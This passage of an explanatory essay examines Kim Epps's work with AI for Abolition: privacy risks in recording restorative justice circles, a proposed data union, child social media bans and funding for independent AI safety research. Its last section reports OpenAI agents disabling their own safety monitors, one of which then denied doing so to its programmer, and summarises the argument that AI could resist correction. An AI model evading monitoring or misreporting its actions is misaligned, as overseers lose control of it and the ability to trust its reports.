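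They might also want different principles. The constitution would come from a few American practitioners who mostly share a political outlook. A mediator who works alongside the courts could reasonably reject its principle about laws getting in the way. Even abolitionists would need to revise it from time to time, since Wang and colleagues describe abolitionism as "constantly expanding and evolving".

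### Records of justice sessions

Several of the seven uses would create sensitive records. If the boy admits in the circle that he also took a bicycle in March, a transcript could become evidence against him, and tone analysis could add a note that he sounded insincere. Debriefing is risky too, because a practitioner who talks to a chatbot after a hard session will probably describe the people in it.

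Wang and colleagues say very little about safeguards. They hope their work will lead to "data stewardship practices", and they draw on trauma-informed computing, in which designers consider how technology can contribute to people's trauma. They don't say who would have to consent to a recording, where it would go, how long anyone would keep it or what a practitioner should do if a court asked for it. Their short paper is about choosing a model, so it didn't have to answer all these questions, but someone has to before the first recording. According to Salinas, AI for Abolition was looking for people with cryptography skills in 2024, so it may have anticipated the problem.

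Encryption helps protect transcripts from thieves, but it doesn't entitle a practitioner to refuse a court order. Commercial models also usually require sending the transcript to a company's servers. A small model on the practitioner's own computer would avoid that, which is a good reason, besides cost, for the team to prefer the simplest model that works.

The legal protection depends on the state, and it can't undo a leak. A 2021 Illinois law generally keeps what people say in a restorative justice process out of civil, criminal and juvenile cases, with exceptions such as preventing serious harm. In California, where Epps works, section 1119 of the Evidence Code keeps what people say in mediation out of noncriminal proceedings, but not out of criminal prosecutions, which an abolitionist would fear most. An informal community circle also might not count as mediation.

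The practitioners wanted data to show funders. One expected funders to ask how many people she had helped and whether fewer of them had reoffended, and she wanted figures to win grants "in the weird capitalist non-profit place that we exist in". Much of that data can be collected without recording the circles. A practitioner can tally on paper how many circles she held and how many agreements people kept, though in a small town with one circle a year even a count could identify someone. A first version of the tool limited to leaflets, agendas and simple totals would give practitioners much of the help they asked for without creating transcripts that a prosecutor could demand.

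## Power over AI companies: public education, a data union and regulation

Even a modest tool for practitioners would probably run on a large company's model. Much of Epps's other work is about those companies. In her 2026 interview with Echoing Green, she said the harm comes from the "oligarchs" who run AI companies and, above all, from the people who finance them. She described the technology as "just their vehicle" for gathering resources and power. In her view, they do this mostly through regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the officials who are supposed to control it. She wishes people feared these men more than the idea that AI models will "rise up against us".

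She gave no example of a captured regulator. But if she is right, the public needs some power over the companies themselves. AI for Abolition and Epps have sought it through education, a union for people who produce data, and tougher regulation.

### Teaching people about AI

According to the Roddenberry Fellowship's profile, AI for Abolition runs workshops to explain AI and its biases to schools and grassroots groups. The profile also mentions seminars and other resources, but neither it nor any later profile describes what the workshops cover, how many people have attended or what they learned. No syllabus or evaluation seems to be public.

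The organisers could run a simple evaluation by asking a group of teenagers, before the workshop and again three months later, why two people get different videos from the same app. Epps knows how to do much harder studies. A forthcoming journal article she wrote with three colleagues uses repeated short surveys to study how adolescents apply digital literacy skills in daily life.

Epps's own teaching is much better documented. Her CV lists staff training at a school in Topanga, California, in 2023, a residency at Bennett College in 2023 and 2024, and outreach with Black Lives Matter Grassroots that began in 2022. AI for Abolition wants to reach audiences like these, and some of the sessions may have been its workshops. But the CV lists them as her outreach, and the work with Black Lives Matter Grassroots began before AI for Abolition did.

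The same goes for "Navigating the AI Maze", a three-panel series she curated and moderated for the Library Foundation of Los Angeles in 2024. A speaker biography from the Los Angeles Public Library mentions AI for Abolition only as an organisation she co-leads.

DK Children published Epps's picture book for children aged five to nine, *A Kids Book About AI Bias*, in March 2025. According to Damiani, the book starts from the premise that AI isn't really helpful unless it works fairly for everyone, and it tells children they can speak up about technology without being engineers or adults.

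Epps reaches far more people through short videos, which have had over 25 million views. A view may last only a few seconds, so the number is poor evidence of learning. She told Echoing Green that it is ironic to discuss these harms on a platform that she thinks contributes to them.

### The California Data Union

Because understanding an app doesn't give people the power to change it, AI for Abolition proposes a California Data Union. According to the MovingWorlds profile, the union will represent "Data Laborers", people whose use of technology generates the data behind AI. By the profile's definition, that is practically everyone in California who is online. They would bargain collectively with technology companies for fair pay, "comprehensive data rights" and policies that reduce harm.

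The union does not appear to exist yet. The profile describes it in the future tense, and there is no sign that it has members or has approached a company. The closest recorded activity is a lecture Epps gave at the University of California, Los Angeles, in February 2025, "Building Collective Youth Power Through Data Unions".

Its name for its members depends on the idea that producing data is work. When a teenager watches one video to the end and skips the next, the app records both choices and uses them to improve what it shows other people. Miller's *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts* describes a 2026 paper by Tae Wan Kim and Nicholas Vincent that calls such activity a "thin form of labor". Kim and Vincent complain that companies treat it like horse manure, a by-product that happens to be useful.

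Epps applied the idea to young people in a January 2024 op-ed for The Progressive, "The Child Labor Driving AI Development", which treats their online activity as "a form of labor". Governments usually respond to child labour by banning it, and few people would accept better pay for the children as a solution. Taken literally, her argument supports keeping children off social media, which she opposes. She could avoid this conclusion by asking governments to let children use the apps but ban companies from training AI on their data.

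Jonker, a scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the ordinary idea of work mostly excludes producing data, because people associate work with effort and importance. But he points out that labour law exists largely to protect people in a weak bargaining position, and platform users are in a similar one. That is a better basis for a data union, since it doesn't depend on persuading people that using a platform is work.

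### What a member's data might earn

In 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year to train AI on posts from the site. Reddit had about 73 million daily users at the time. If it had split the money equally among them, each would have received about 82 cents a year.

Advertising brings in more. Facebook earned over $200 per user in the United States and Canada in 2023. If a union could win 5 percent of that for its members, each would get about $10 a year, before the union's costs.

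No one would join for 82 cents a year, but the same amount from each of 35 million Californians comes to nearly $29 million a year, enough to pay for lawyers and engineers. Freedman (2023), in the law review note *Data Unions*, similarly doubts that payments to individuals are practical and proposes that a union charge companies for access and use the money to protect its members. Freedman also warns that paying people for data would encourage them to hand over more of it. Fair pay is therefore the weakest of the California union's three demands.

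### Whether companies would bargain

A data union would have trouble with free riders. If it persuaded a company to track people less, non-members would benefit too, so they would have little reason to join. Their data could also undermine members' efforts to protect their own. Freedman imagines two neighbours with similar lives, one of whom gives away her location data while the other keeps his private. A company can learn a good deal about him from her data.

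Freedman prefers a union that covers a whole area and has the same rules for all its residents. A statewide union would fit this model well if everyone in California belonged to it. But a voluntary union can only bind the people who join, and Freedman leaves open whether a compulsory one would need a new law. A compulsory union would also impose the majority's choices on residents who disagree, including those who would happily trade their data for a free service.

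Companies could refuse to negotiate. American employers generally have to bargain with a union their employees have chosen, but platforms have no such duty to their users. The union's main threat would be a data strike, in which members withhold their data. Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute report that such strikes can make data-driven products work less well, especially when they target particular features. If a million Californians stopped sharing data, a company would still have the other 34 million, as well as everything it had already collected. It would probably notice more if most of one city's restaurant reviewers stopped at once.

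Competition law is another obstacle, because sellers who agree on a common price usually break it. Workers' unions can negotiate wages partly because federal law and California's Cartwright Act don't treat labour as a commodity. A data union that demanded a common price might need a court to accept that data is labour, and Jonker's account of the ordinary idea of work suggests how a company would argue that it isn't. Freedman's plan could make the problem worse because it treats the pooled data as the union's property, and members selling property together look more like a cartel than a workforce.

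Privacy law is more helpful. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents tell a company to delete their personal data or stop selling it, and lets them appoint an agent to make the request. A union could make these requests for thousands of members on the same day under existing law. However, the right to stop sales doesn't generally prevent a company from using data it collected itself. The act also voids contracts in which people waive their rights, so the union probably couldn't promise a buyer that members wouldn't withdraw their data. Since 2026, the state has also run a free service that sends a single deletion request to every registered data broker, which is the easiest service a new union could have offered.

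### Children and social media

Since a union would struggle to make companies negotiate, regulation matters more. Epps would rather impose "very heavy sanctions" on a handful of companies than regulate millions of households. When Echoing Green asked her about Australia's and France's social media bans for children, she said that no research shows they will improve young people's mental health or protect them from exploitation. She also doubted that governments could enforce the bans, which she called "a little bit like political theater". She worries most that politicians will count a ban as a victory and lose interest in the companies.

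She has some experience of how hard it is to opt out. During what she calls her "analog year", she went to Vermont without her smartphone and found that the parking meters took only coins or a QR code. Opting out is a lot to ask of a family with a thirteen-year-old if an adult expert on technology finds it difficult.

But Australia's ban regulates companies. Platforms that don't take reasonable steps to keep out under-16s risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, and the law doesn't punish children or their parents. A better objection is that an age limit leaves the product unchanged for everyone old enough to use it.

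Epps also demands stronger evidence for bans than for her own proposal. She says the research on social media and young people's mental health is less clear than many assume, yet the sanctions she proposes would punish companies for "the harms that we assume they are producing". She does see one benefit in the bans, because researchers will be able to compare countries that adopt them with countries that don't.

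### Who should pay for safety research

Evidence is also lacking on chatbots, for which Epps has a more detailed proposal. On 1 December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million for independent studies in *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health*. Later that month, in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) accused the company of paying for research too small to find answers while withholding the data that would help most. They write that a week before OpenAI announced the grants, its lawyers had denied that the company was to blame for the suicide of a California teenager who had used ChatGPT.

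OpenAI's programme allowed budgets from $5,000 to $100,000. Matias and Epps compare this with the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024, which was $642,918. OpenAI's whole programme would have paid for about three such grants. Matias and Epps also want OpenAI to let researchers study records of how people use its products, with privacy protections.

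They overstate the problem when they say that underfunded studies "inevitably produce inconclusive results". A grant of $80,000 can pay for a useful set of interviews or a pilot that shows whether a large study is worth running. Their complaint about data is stronger, because even a well-funded researcher can't see what a distressed user typed and how the chatbot answered. Epps also co-wrote a paper with eleven others, now under review, that proposes a way around this, in which people donate their own data to a research centre.

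Matias and Epps add that corporate money makes the public trust scientists less. In their own research, grieving families who blamed a technology company refused to talk to scientists it had funded. Epps has taken such money herself, through her $50,000 Spotify fellowship. By her article's standard, that is a reason to be more careful with her research on Spotify's recommendations, though it doesn't make her wrong about OpenAI.

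They propose that AI companies give 3 to 5 percent of their annual research budgets to independent safety science. The idea comes from the sociologist Alondra Nelson and is modelled on the Human Genome Project, which set aside the same share for ethical, legal and social questions. OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, according to press reports. Three percent of that is about $200 million, a hundred times the size of the company's grant programme.

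However, the American part of the genome project was mostly publicly funded, so the scholars who studied its ethics weren't funded by a company with a product to defend. Research funded by AI firms would again be hard to trust unless someone else controlled the money. Matias and Epps call for "genuinely-independent" research, but they don't say who would choose the projects.

OpenAI has since defended the programme indirectly, though it isn't clear that it was replying to the article. In January 2026 it said it had received more than 1,000 applications. This shows that many researchers wanted the money, but not that the grants were large enough. OpenAI then committed $5 million to independent studies of people aged 13 to 17 in *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026). That is still less than eight median federal grants, and more money wouldn't resolve the complaint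 about data unless the researchers also got access to the records.

### Company power and AI catastrophe

Epps dismisses people who think AI might escape human control, referring to their "weird fanfiction". But some of the best-known researchers in the field take the possibility seriously. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued that companies are racing to build systems that pursue goals on their own, although nobody knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Even without any malice toward people, a capable system with the wrong goal could resist correction, because correction would stop it from reaching that goal.

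OpenAI has since reported behaviour of the kind that worries them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one of the company's agents switched off security alerts on 3 October while repairing a testing system. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it hadn't. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports the denial. OpenAI said it did not yet know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

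Both cases were internal coding jobs and far from catastrophic, and the first agent may only have taken its instructions too literally. But the second case is hard to reconcile with Epps's view of AI as an instrument of its owners, because nobody at OpenAI had an obvious interest in an agent that misled its own programmer.

The episode also supports her because the public learned of it when OpenAI chose to publish it, and outsiders can't easily check what the company left out. Company power may make a loss of control more likely, since executives who have captured their regulator can release a system before anyone knows how to control it. People worried about either company power or loss of control could therefore support independent research with access to company records. Bengio and colleagues asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, which is much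 more money than Epps asks for.

The two concerns conflict over who should have the most powerful AI. Epps wants to spread computing power more widely, and AI for Abolition promises open-source tools. Many people who fear a loss of control would rather restrict the most advanced models to a few licensed developers, because a developer can't recall a model once people can download it. Epps could reply that licences would suit the largest companies, which can afford the paperwork and would help write the rules. Both dangers are real, and a policy that reduces one can increase the other. The conflict matters much less for the small tools that AI for Abolition could afford to build, since a program that drafts leaflets and agendas doesn't need a frontier model.
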